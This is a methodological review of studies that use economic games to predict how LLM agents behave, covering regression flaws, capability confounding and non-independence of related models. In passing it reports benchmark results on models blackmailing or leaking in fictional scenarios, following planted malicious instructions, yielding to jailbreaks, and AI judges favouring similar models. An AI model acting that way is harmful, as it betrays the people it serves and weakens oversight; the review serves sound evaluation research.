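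*θ*ᵢ stands for the model's six game scores, *x*ₖ for the task, budget and other conditions, and *b*ᵢ for the model's capabilities. The capability controls are a test of following instructions (IFEval), a test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), the number of parameters, and whether the model reasons at length before answering. The revision added a mathematics test, MATH-500. *ε*ᵢₖ is the variation the other terms don't explain.

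Kumar and colleagues estimated both levels together, which let the report scores influence the game scores that were supposed to predict them. Because a firm choosing a model has only the game results, the revision includes a stricter version that estimates the game scores from the games alone. In that version, the share of variation explained fell from 53% to 41% for quality and from 29% to 25% for completeness. Those percentages include what the controls explain, so the games' own contribution is smaller. Most coefficients for these two outcomes shrank, but all kept their signs.

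Some of the capability controls have odd values. GPT-OSS 20B scores 30.1 on IFEval, while no other model scores below 54.5, and Qwen3.5-9B scores 51.2 on MATH-500, while the older Qwen3-8B scores 87.4. Kumar and colleagues measured both low scores themselves, and how those models format answers may account for part of the gap. Where a control is a poor measure of a model's ability, a game score can reflect some of the ability that the control missed.

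### Coefficients that changed sign

The table shows how much the predicted report score changes when a game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that includes zero.

| Game score | Quality, April | Quality, October | Completeness, April | Completeness, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | 0.091 | −0.039 | 0.150 | −0.096 |
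| Collective-risk contribution | 0.012 | 0.013 | −0.004* | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.146 | −0.162 | −0.216 | −0.232 |
| Taking from the common pool | 0.827 | 0.651 | 0.748 | 0.043* |
| Taking despite possible sanctions | −0.632 | −0.520 | −0.578 | 0.311 |
| Public goods | 0.321 | 0.151 | 0.001* | −0.268 |

The effects on accuracy were smaller. In October, an increase of one standard deviation in weakest-link effort was associated with accuracy that was 0.019 higher, and the same increase in O-Ring withdrawal was associated with accuracy that was 0.023 lower.

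In April, Kumar and colleagues reported that models that gave more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate, more complete and of higher quality. Their revised abstract still makes that claim for models that coordinate well in games, but the October coefficients support it only for accuracy. Other things being equal, models that gave more effort in the weakest-link game wrote less complete, lower-quality reports. Only the coefficient for O-Ring withdrawal has the same sign for every outcome in both versions.

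The two common-pool games are nearly identical, so models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other, and the regression divides one pattern between two large coefficients of opposite sign. One coefficient suggests that taking from the common pool raises quality by 0.651, which is most of the scale and can't be the effect of greed alone. The sum of the two coefficients is easier to interpret. In the October analysis, a model one standard deviation greedier in both games would score about 0.13 higher on quality and 0.35 higher on completeness. A firm that rejected greedy models would therefore have rejected some that wrote better and more complete reports.

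In the April version, Kumar and colleagues suggested that models that take more resources simply produce more at every stage. They also thought that continuing to take tokens under the threat of sanctions was a sign of trouble, because it went with worse reports. In the October analysis, it went with better reports.

### 3,473 rows, 41 models

A model's game scores are the same in every row of data about that model, so the 3,473 rows contain only 41 different sets of game scores. The regression also includes five model-level capability controls, which leaves fewer than four models for each of the 11 quantities that vary between models.

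The prediction equation has no term for the individual model or its family. Suppose Qwen3-8B writes better reports than its game and capability scores suggest, perhaps because it was trained on many similar reports. The reports in all 93 of its rows will then be better than predicted for the same reason, but the equation treats the rows as 93 independent observations. The allowance for noise in the game scores doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for what the model's reports have in common.

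When groups are of equal size, the variance of an estimate for something that differs only between groups grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of rows per model and *ρ* is the correlation between the unexplained parts of two rows from the same model. The study has about 85 rows per model. If *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 84 × 0.1 = 9.4, and the standard errors should be about three times as large (√9.4 = 3.1). Even a *ρ* of 0.01 would make them a third larger, and a *ρ* of 0.3 would make them five times larger.

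The rows are also spread unevenly across models, from 6 for Gemma 4 31B to 179 for a small Granite model from IBM. This raises the multiplier at *ρ* = 0.1 to about 3.5. The small Granite model has about 30 times as many rows as the far more capable Gemma model, so a firm interested in strong models learns little about them from a regression that counts every row equally.

Tripling the width of the October intervals would leave no clear effect of weakest-link effort on any outcome. The O-Ring effect would remain clear for all three outcomes, though only narrowly for accuracy. The adjustment is rough because nobody has published the value of *ρ*, but differences between the two versions of the study suggest that the intervals are too narrow. The interval for weakest-link effort and completeness ran from 0.079 to 0.218 in April and from −0.146 to −0.045 in October. The coefficient for taking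 tokens despite sanctions moved even further, from between −0.731 and −0.425 to between 0.199 and 0.419. The added mathematics control changes what the coefficients mean, so they needn't match exactly, but estimates with intervals this narrow shouldn't usually change sign.

The remedy is to add a term *u*ᵢ to the equation to account for each model's peculiarities, and another term for its family. Kumar and colleagues included a family term in a separate regression about play in the games, where it made a noticeable difference, but left it out when they predicted the reports. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) analysed 276 pairings of just 23 models using a mixed-effects regression, which allows for each model's own tendencies.

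### What O-Ring withdrawal measures

The O-Ring game takes its name from the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The ten players share a pool of 200 units, and each pays 1 for every unit withdrawn. A team of five produces

1,000 × (units left in the pool / 200) × (*w*₁/10) × (*w*₂/10) × … × (*w*₅/10)

where *w*₁ to *w*₅ are its members' withdrawals. Both teams must produce at least 50 for anyone to be paid, and then all ten players get 20 each. If everyone withdraws the same amount, the results are:

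| Each withdraws | Left in the pool | Each team produces | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 140 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 10 |

Players contribute by withdrawing, so a higher withdrawal isn't simply less cooperative. Raising the withdrawal from 5 to 6 turns a loss for everyone into the best result in the table. Raising it from 6 to 10 wastes money, but both teams still succeed. When all ten players withdraw the same amount, depleting the pool never outweighs the extra work.

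Withdrawing more than 6 can even be generous. Suppose one of your teammates withdraws only 5 and the other eight players withdraw 6. If you also withdraw 6, your team produces 46 and all ten players lose. If you withdraw 7, your team produces 53 and all ten get paid, though you bear the extra cost.

The negative coefficient could therefore mean two things. If most models withdrew more than 6, the high scorers were wasteful, and it would make sense that they did worse at a job with a budget. If most withdrew less than 6, the high scorers contributed more to their teams and still wrote worse reports. Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that models which invest in team production do better, which fits only the first reading. The minimum also varies with team size. With the other parameters unchanged, it is 4 units each for teams of three and 8 for teams of eight, and they tested both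 sizes. Scoring each model by its distance from the right amount for its team would make the result much easier to interpret.

### Good reports and good conduct

None of the three outcomes measures how agents treated one another. A team could write an excellent report even if one agent ignored every request for help, or a poor one because all its members were bad at statistics. Team members also had no reason to compete, since they shared a goal and none earned more by taking a larger share of the budget. This is closer to the setting of *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, where agents lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result there, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, so agents can fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by exploiting each other. But behavior in such a setting is weak evidence of how a purchasing agent would act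 if it could keep a supplier's deposit.

Kumar and colleagues looked for a link between the games and what agents wrote to their teammates. They counted 109 cooperative terms and 98 self-interested ones in the teams' discussions. After correcting for testing several categories, they found that no category was significantly related to how close a model had come to the best group outcome in the games. A test with 41 models could miss a moderate relation, and counting words is a crude way to detect cooperation. The recorded tool calls would allow a better test, such as measuring how often one team asked another to redo resource-intensive work without a good reason.

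The scores came from an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated 1,239 of the same conditions, and the two judges' ratings correlated 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. Two human experts also rated 50 reports. On the original scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.68 points for quality, 0.82 for completeness and 0.76 for accuracy. Kumar and colleagues consider this good alignment. For comparison, giving every report a 3 would produce an average difference of 1.2 points if the experts' ratings were spread evenly over the scale.

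Contreras's questionnaire study showed that an AI judge's ratings can share something with the predictor that people's ratings don't, which is why errors of this kind matter. The experts' 50 ratings are too few to test whether game scores predict human judgments across 41 models.

How the teams are arranged could matter as much as the choice of model. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tracked whether information survived as agents passed it along. Across four models, the pattern of who communicated with whom explained 7% to 40% of the variance, comparable to the effect of the model. Agents that had to combine several conflicting inputs tended to drop requirements that came from only one of them. A single score per model can't predict such losses. Kumar and colleagues used the same sequence of four teams throughout, so their study didn't test the effect of arrangement.

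### A cheap way to screen models

The study shows that, among these 41 models, choices in short games are associated with results on a very different task. The O-Ring association is the most likely to be real, because it appeared for all three outcomes, persisted when the researchers estimated game scores separately, and remained after the revision. Other researchers can now test this specific prediction on models that weren't used to find it. Kumar and colleagues haven't done so, since they used every model's reports to estimate the coefficients.

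The games also use fewer tokens than the science task. About 20 simulations give a reasonably stable score, and Kumar and colleagues report that these use under 1,000 tokens. That figure seems to cover only one player's answers, since ten players writing ten tokens each would use 2,000 over 20 one-round games, before counting the prompts. Even so, a single run of the science task used 164,000 tokens for the median model. A firm could test dozens of candidate models with the games and run the full task with only a few, if game scores prove to be a reliable way to choose them.

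These games are less certain to work for the most capable models. Kumar and colleagues left out leading commercial models, partly so that the judges would never rate their own reports. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in one-shot dilemmas, so some of these games might not distinguish between newer models.

### Predicting one game from another

Other researchers have tested predictions on decisions they held out, but those decisions were also moves in games. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. After observing a model in only 5 to 10 scenarios, they could forecast its behavior in held-out scenarios. On average, their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation (*R*² of 0.51, with a maximum of 0.70).

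This is better evidence of prediction than a regression fitted to all the data, but it only tests prediction from some games to others, where the model still reads about a strategic situation and makes a choice. If a few games leave half the variation in other games unexplained, they will probably leave more unexplained in a long negotiation with a supplier. Za and colleagues also found that models from different families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. A forecast made before a firm writes its agent's instructions could therefore be wrong for some models and not for others.

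*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to judge such forecasts. It covers seven one-shot tasks, including the public goods and trust games, each with several wordings. One prediction rule learns from a model's play under some of the wordings, and a second learns from its play under a new wording. Both then predict further choices under the new wording. If the first rule does much worse than the second, the behavior is predictable but doesn't carry over between wordings. If both do badly, the model's choices are hard to predict even from its play under the same wording.

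*BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a task that looks similar, in which models predict choices in one game from observations of other games. But this task measures how well a model forecasts a given set of choices, and a model could be very good at that whether or not it cooperates itself.

Potter and colleagues found that pairs of models cooperated more when they represented the same texts in similar ways internally. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. Copies of one model are usually as similar as partners can be, so the all-copy science teams may have worked together more smoothly than mixed teams would. A purchasing agent, by contrast, will often deal with an agent built on another developer's model.

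The science data would allow the same kind of comparison as in the study of portability. Researchers could predict a model's ecology reports from its game scores and, separately, from its reports on the other three tasks, then compare the accuracy of the two predictions. They would have to fit the game-based prediction on the other models only, as a firm would have to do with a model it had never used.

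## Separating cooperation from general capability

A capable model may score well on a cooperation game because it reads the payoff table correctly, and agents built on it may rarely overdraw a shared account because they read the budget correctly. The game score would then seem to predict good conduct, even though general capability explains both. Buyers can already look up capability scores for most models, so a game score is worth collecting only if adding it to those scores improves the prediction (incremental validity).

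### Testing what the game adds

Suppose researchers have a capability score, a cooperation score and a later record of agents' conduct for each of several dozen models. They can test the game in four steps:

1. Set some models aside, keeping models from the same family together.
2. Using the remaining models, fit an equation that predicts conduct from capability alone.
3. Using the same models, fit another equation that includes the game score as well.
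4. Predict the conduct of the models they set aside with each equation and compare the errors, then repeat with other families set aside.

A partial correlation gives a quick summary of what the game adds. It is the correlation between game and outcome after removing what capability predicts about each. With *g* for the game, *y* for the outcome and *c* for capability, it is

(*r*<sub>gy</sub> − *r*<sub>gc</sub>*r*<sub>cy</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>gc</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>cy</sub>²))

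Suppose game scores correlate at 0.50 with conduct in deployment and at 0.70 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.60 with conduct. The partial correlation between game scores and conduct, controlling for capability, is then (0.50 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.14. Capability alone explains 36% of the variation in conduct, and adding the game raises this to about 37%. A game that correlated at only 0.30 with conduct but was unrelated to capability would raise it to 45%. A firm that already has capability scores should therefore not choose a game based only on its correlation with conduct.

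The comparison has to use models that were left out of the fitting, because adding any score improves the fit to the others. With 25 models, a column of random numbers would raise the share of variance explained by almost three percentage points on average, more than twice what this game really adds. Estimating an extra coefficient also adds error to predictions for new models. If scores are normally distributed and fewer than about 54 independent models are used for fitting, including this game would make those predictions slightly worse on average, even though it contains some real information.

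*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) applies part of this procedure to 29 language models. It tests whether scores on translated benchmarks help predict scores on tests written in the language itself, beyond what model size and a reading test already predict. Adding the translated scores improved prediction by 0.5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test and question type. The paper also repeats the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different model family each time. This shows whether a result depends on one family, but it doesn't test predictions for the family left out.

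### A noisy capability score makes the game look useful

Controlling for a capability score removes only the part of capability that the score measures. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrated this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the noisy ratings, ice cream sales appeared to improve predictions of deaths 92% of the time.

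More data makes this mistake more likely, because a larger study is better at detecting the correlation that the noisy control leaves behind. In one of their examples with only 30 observations, the false-positive rate was 12%, compared with the intended 5%. Small panels of models may therefore produce fewer of these false positives, but mainly because they have little statistical power to detect any effect.

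Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relations between the underlying traits and allow for noise in each measure. If researchers don't know how reliable a measure is, they can repeat the analysis under a range of assumptions. Doing this for the capability score in the worked example gives:

| Assumed reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation between game and conduct |
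|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | −0.26 |

The game's whole contribution disappears at a reliability of 0.84, which psychologists would usually consider good.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting correlations between model scores for measurement error using the upper confidence bound of each score's reliability. This keeps the correction small, which is cautious for an ordinary correlation. But when researchers control for capability, assuming that the capability measure is highly reliable makes the game look more predictive, so they should also try the lower bound.

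### *Safetywashing* and the general capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced a simple way to check safety benchmarks for this problem. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This single score captured 71% of the variation across the benchmarks. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer:

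| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Knowledge of what is right correlated positively with general capability, while scores on the two tests of what models tend to do correlated negatively with it. A cooperation game is supposed to test what models tend to do. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and tendency without measuring a benchmark's correlation with capability, and they recommend that every new safety benchmark report that correlation.

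Their results also suggest how noisy a capability control might be. The capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average. If each is a noisy measure of one general ability, a single benchmark has a reliability of about 0.68. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of two benchmarks has a reliability of 0.81, and an average of 12 has 0.96. In the worked example, a researcher who controlled for only two benchmarks could mistake capability's contribution for the game's.

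The method doesn't measure incremental validity by itself, because it compares tests only with other tests, not with agents' conduct. A game that correlated 0.82 with capability might still improve predictions of that conduct. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and correlations across such a wide range may be much higher than among the strong models on a buyer's shortlist.

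### Safety tests that disagree

Averaging several tests reduces noise only if they measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that this assumption was reasonable for capability benchmarks but often not for safety ones. It compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models, after excluding eight others that separated models poorly or had formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero.

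Some safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. For example, a question in the bias benchmark BBQ is which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model could get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The result of a cooperation game is just as ambiguous if the model may have misread the payoffs.

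Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was also a better predictor of their agreement than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. Two payoff-table games could therefore agree because of their format, and a knowledge quiz wouldn't control for that. A better control would be to have models calculate payoffs from the same tables. Researchers could then test whether the game still predicts conduct among models that understand it equally well.

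The study didn't control for the general ability that may drive scores on many benchmarks. The researchers suggest doing so in future work with a first principal component, as Ren and colleagues did.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an incremental validity study because it compared safety scores with behavior on separate tasks. The researchers ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge asks a model whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in what they read, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The capability score was the average of a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

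The three outcomes were success on 40 retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail or leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The table gives rank correlations, with higher scores always meaning better or safer. The last three rows control for capability.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
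|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (safe actions recognized as safe) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

AgentDojo is missing because only five models completed it. After controlling for capability, the only clear association was between AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this resembles predicting one game from another. The smaller correlations don't show that the other benchmarks are useless, because with 18 models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 or larger for the study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

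More capable models succeeded at more tasks but seemed more willing to blackmail or leak. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues added newer models to check this. On a common capability scale, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.45 for the original 21 models, −0.16 for all 40, and 0.07 for the 19 new models alone. The intervals for −0.45, −0.16 and the change all include zero, so the study doesn't establish that capability made models behave worse or that newer models differ.

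The relation also varied by developer:

| Developer | Models | Correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

These groups are so small that four models would line up perfectly in one direction or the other by chance one time in twelve. Still, the differences show how a single adjustment for capability could go wrong. It would predict worse behavior from OpenAI's more capable models, when those in the sample behaved better. A game score that rose with capability among OpenAI's models could then seem to add information only because it corrected this error.

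Models with similar capability also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Capability therefore leaves much of the difference in behavior for a disposition measure to explain, but differences between developers remained large after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. Where there are enough models, researchers should test whether a game score improves on predictions based on both capability and developer.

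An agent can also appear safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. AgentHarm's published score counts both refusals and failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe, and its safest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of the weakest in the study. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can't work the payment tool will never overdraw a shared budget, so researchers should record attempted payments as well as completed ones.

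The two halves of the questions gave almost the same ranking of the models, so the capability scores were precise. But the scores cover knowledge and not planning or tool use. Wang and colleagues also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they call all their analyses exploratory. The outcomes they measured were test results, so the audit shows how to adjust for capability but not whether a safety score predicts how deployed agents behave.

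### When controlling removes too much

Capability might also cause cooperation. A capable model may predict that a supplier who feels cheated won't deal with it again, and so treat the supplier fairly. In that case, researchers who control for capability would remove some of the cooperation they wanted to measure.

Suppose a model's conduct depends on its true cooperativeness, and the two correlate at 0.70. Capability correlates with cooperativeness at 0.80 and affects conduct only by making models more cooperative. If the game measures cooperativeness with a reliability of 0.60, its scores correlate with conduct at 0.54, but at only 0.30 after controlling for capability. Capability alone explains 31% of the variation in conduct, and adding the game scores explains another six percentage points. A reader could conclude that cooperativeness hardly matters, even though in this example capability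 affects conduct only through cooperativeness.

Capability could also make models less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in public goods games, while traditional models did better. But Tewolde and colleagues observed defection in one-shot games both with and without reasoning. These results may differ because of the games or the models, and neither study measured conduct outside a game.

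The correlations can't show which account is right. *Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that different causal stories can produce the same data and that only an intervention can distinguish them. In some models, researchers can switch reasoning on and off, which they can't do with people, and see whether game play and conduct change together. Without such an experiment, they should report the game's correlation with conduct before and after controlling for capability.

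### What buyers, developers and theorists want to know

A buyer choosing among shortlisted models wants the game to improve on the predictions it could make from leaderboards and developer names. That improvement is useful whether the game measures cooperation or an ability that the leaderboards miss. Noise in the capability score is also acceptable, provided that the buyer will use the same leaderboards later and the improvement holds up on models that researchers set aside for testing. A buyer with no capability scores can use the ordinary correlation between game results and conduct.

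Developers need to know whether a change in training improved a model's conduct or only made it more capable. They can compare versions of one model that have similar capability but different training, which avoids many of the differences between companies. If cooperation rises with capability in a developer's own models, the developer shouldn't credit its safety training for the rise.

Kumar and colleagues claimed, after controlling for several capability measures, that cooperativeness is a trait separate from ability. This theoretical claim is the hardest of these claims to support because it requires correcting for noise in the controls. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding and a control with a reliability of 0.80, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.30 took about 180 cases, and detecting one of 0.10 took about 1,600. By comparison, the benchmark study had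 53 models from only 31 families.

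## How many independent models there are

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from six developers on 18 tendencies, such as flattering the user. Each developer's average came from several hundred answers but only three or four models. Bosnjakovic therefore warns that the p-values, which were calculated as if every answer were separate evidence, are too low.

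With so few models, a single model can change a developer's rank. Meta had the worst average on false balance (giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favors one), but its Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three Anthropic models. Without the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Meta moves from fifth place to third.

The most cautious approach is to count each developer once and test only whether an effect has the same sign for all of them. If it does for six developers, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. For five it is 0.06 and for three 0.25, so a study of three developers can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold this way, however many models it includes. This is probably too strict, because two models from one developer aren't identical. The right count is between the number of developers and the number of models, and depends on how similar models from the same developer are.

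### Related models make related mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than if they picked at random.

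Differences in agreement between pairs of models are better evidence that models are related. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models also agreed for other reasons. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

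*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two models' accuracy would produce by chance. The paper found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. An agent's similarity to an AI judge can therefore affect how the judge rates its conduct.

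Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families label the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

The same calculation shouldn't be used to count the models in a validity study. A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most judges share an error, but if every model's agent overdraws by an extra two percentage points, the models keep their order and the correlation between game scores and overdrafts doesn't change. Dependence reduces the number of independent cases only when some models resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

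Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found both kinds of similarity. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions, usually eight times each. When asked to "Name a tree", the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Related models also shared particular unusual answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 matched a relative most closely, compared with 43 in simulations that allowed for how far each model tends to stray from common answers.

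The other 37 models had their closest match in a different family, so a developer's name is only a rough guide to which models answer alike. Later training can also make models with the same base answer differently. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but V3-0324 gave fairly conventional answers while V3.2 was the third most unusual model in the panel.

### A family tree for models

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. In a sample of 20 whale species and 20 mouse species, a correlation between body size and lifespan mostly reflects the single difference between whales and mice. Phylogenetic comparative methods use a family tree to estimate how much similarity to expect from common descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes their use on languages, which also inherit features from common ancestors.

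Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted methods from population genetics to build such a tree for language models. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and the ways a model continues it are the gene's variants. The method has four steps:

1. Take about 128 lines of mathematics or code, cut each short, and have every model continue each line 32 times.
2. Keep the first four characters of each continuation and calculate how often each model produces each variant.
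3. Calculate the similarity *S* of every pair of models from these frequencies.
4. Turn each similarity into a distance, −log *S*, and use a standard algorithm to join the models into a tree.

With *P*₁ and *P*₂ as the two models' frequencies, and sums over all prompts and variants, the similarity is

*S* = Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

For example, suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. Model A gives the first continuation 80% of the time, model B 60% and model C 10%. The similarity between A and B is 0.94, which gives a distance of 0.06. The similarity between A and C is 0.35, which gives a distance of 1.06.

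Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it mostly grouped them by family. The developers of five models descended from Mistral 7B had published the models' origins, and the method correctly reconstructed the family tree of these five using the mathematics prompts.

The biological comparison has limits. A species' ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B was in the sample alongside its descendants. Most closed models were available only through chat services that add their own text to the prompt, which distorts the measured distances between models. A tree also gives each model one line of descent, but a developer may train a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Two models that complete a line of algebra in similar ways might still treat a supplier's agent differently.

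### What 41 models can show

If the 41 models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* were fully independent, a correlation between game scores and conduct would have to exceed 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

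where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a correlation of 0.30, which would be a good result for a hiring test, *n* is 85.

Now suppose the 41 models come from 12 families of equal size. Relatives may have similar game scores, with a within-family correlation of *ρ*ₓ. They may also behave better or worse than their scores predict in similar ways, with a correlation of *ρ*ₑ. In an ordinary regression, the variance of the estimated effect then grows by a factor of

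1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*ₓ*ρ*ₑ

where *m* is the number of models per family. (The earlier formula for repeated rows about one model is the case where *ρ*ₓ is 1.) With 3.4 models per family and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 1.6, so the 41 models count as about 26.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.30 | True correlation detectable with 80% power |
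|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 15% | 0.73 |
| 26 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.53 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 48% | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.30 |

A study with 26 effective models would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about two times in three. Any significant estimate it did produce would be at least 0.39, which is too high. Results from panels of this size can also be unstable. In the agent-safety audit, the correlation between capability and behavior shrank with newer models.

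The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but Bosnjakovic's results make it plausible for scores. On most of the tendencies, developers' averages varied about as much as models from the same developer did. With three models per developer, that implies a within-family correlation of about 0.4. The tendencies at the extremes imply correlations of about 0.3 and 0.8. If *ρ*ₓ and *ρ*ₑ were equal, 41 models would count as about 35 independent models at 0.3 and about 16 at 0.8. Researchers can't estimate *ρ*ₑ until they have records of conduct.

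With both correlations at 0.5, models from the same 12 families would never count as more than 48 independent models in an ordinary regression, even if each developer supplied hundreds. Reaching 85 would take about 136 models from 40 families. The questionnaire study had enough models, with 244, but its researchers only had to collect answers to questions.

### Shuffling scores and leaving out families

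A permutation test shuffles the game scores many times and counts how often the shuffled scores produce a correlation as strong as the real one. Researchers can adapt it to model families in two ways, which test different hypotheses.

Researchers can average the scores and the conduct within each family and shuffle the averages. This tests whether developers whose models score higher also have better-behaved agents. It treats each family as one data point, so it discards all variation within families. With 12 families, the correlation between averages would need to be about 0.58 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. With three families, only six orderings are possible, so even a one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/6.

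Shuffling scores only among models from the same developer tests whether a developer's higher-scoring models behave better than its lower-scoring ones. This rules out differences between developers as an explanation for the result, but not other differences, such as model size. Parikh used this kind of shuffle on 58 models from six developers and found that newer releases gave more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27, *p* = 0.042). But the releases included both small and large models, and when Parikh compared only models in the same size tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (*p* = 0.42).

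Statistical software also offers standard errors that allow for clusters of related cases, but these need a fair number of clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats 20 as borderline, so a permutation test would suit a panel of 12 families better.

Setting aside one model family at a time, as in the test of what a game adds to capability scores, shows how well a score works for a developer that researchers haven't studied. A buyer considering a new supplier needs to know this. Yax and colleagues tested their tree this way, predicting benchmark scores from models' distances to one another. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores across all families and 0.64 within families. The within-family correlation matters to a buyer choosing between two models from the same developer, and a high correlation across families wouldn't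 guarantee a high one within them.

With a panel of 12 model families, leaving out one family at a time gives only 12 trials of predicting how an unfamiliar developer's models behave. The family left out may also closely resemble one that stayed in.

### Regression on the family tree

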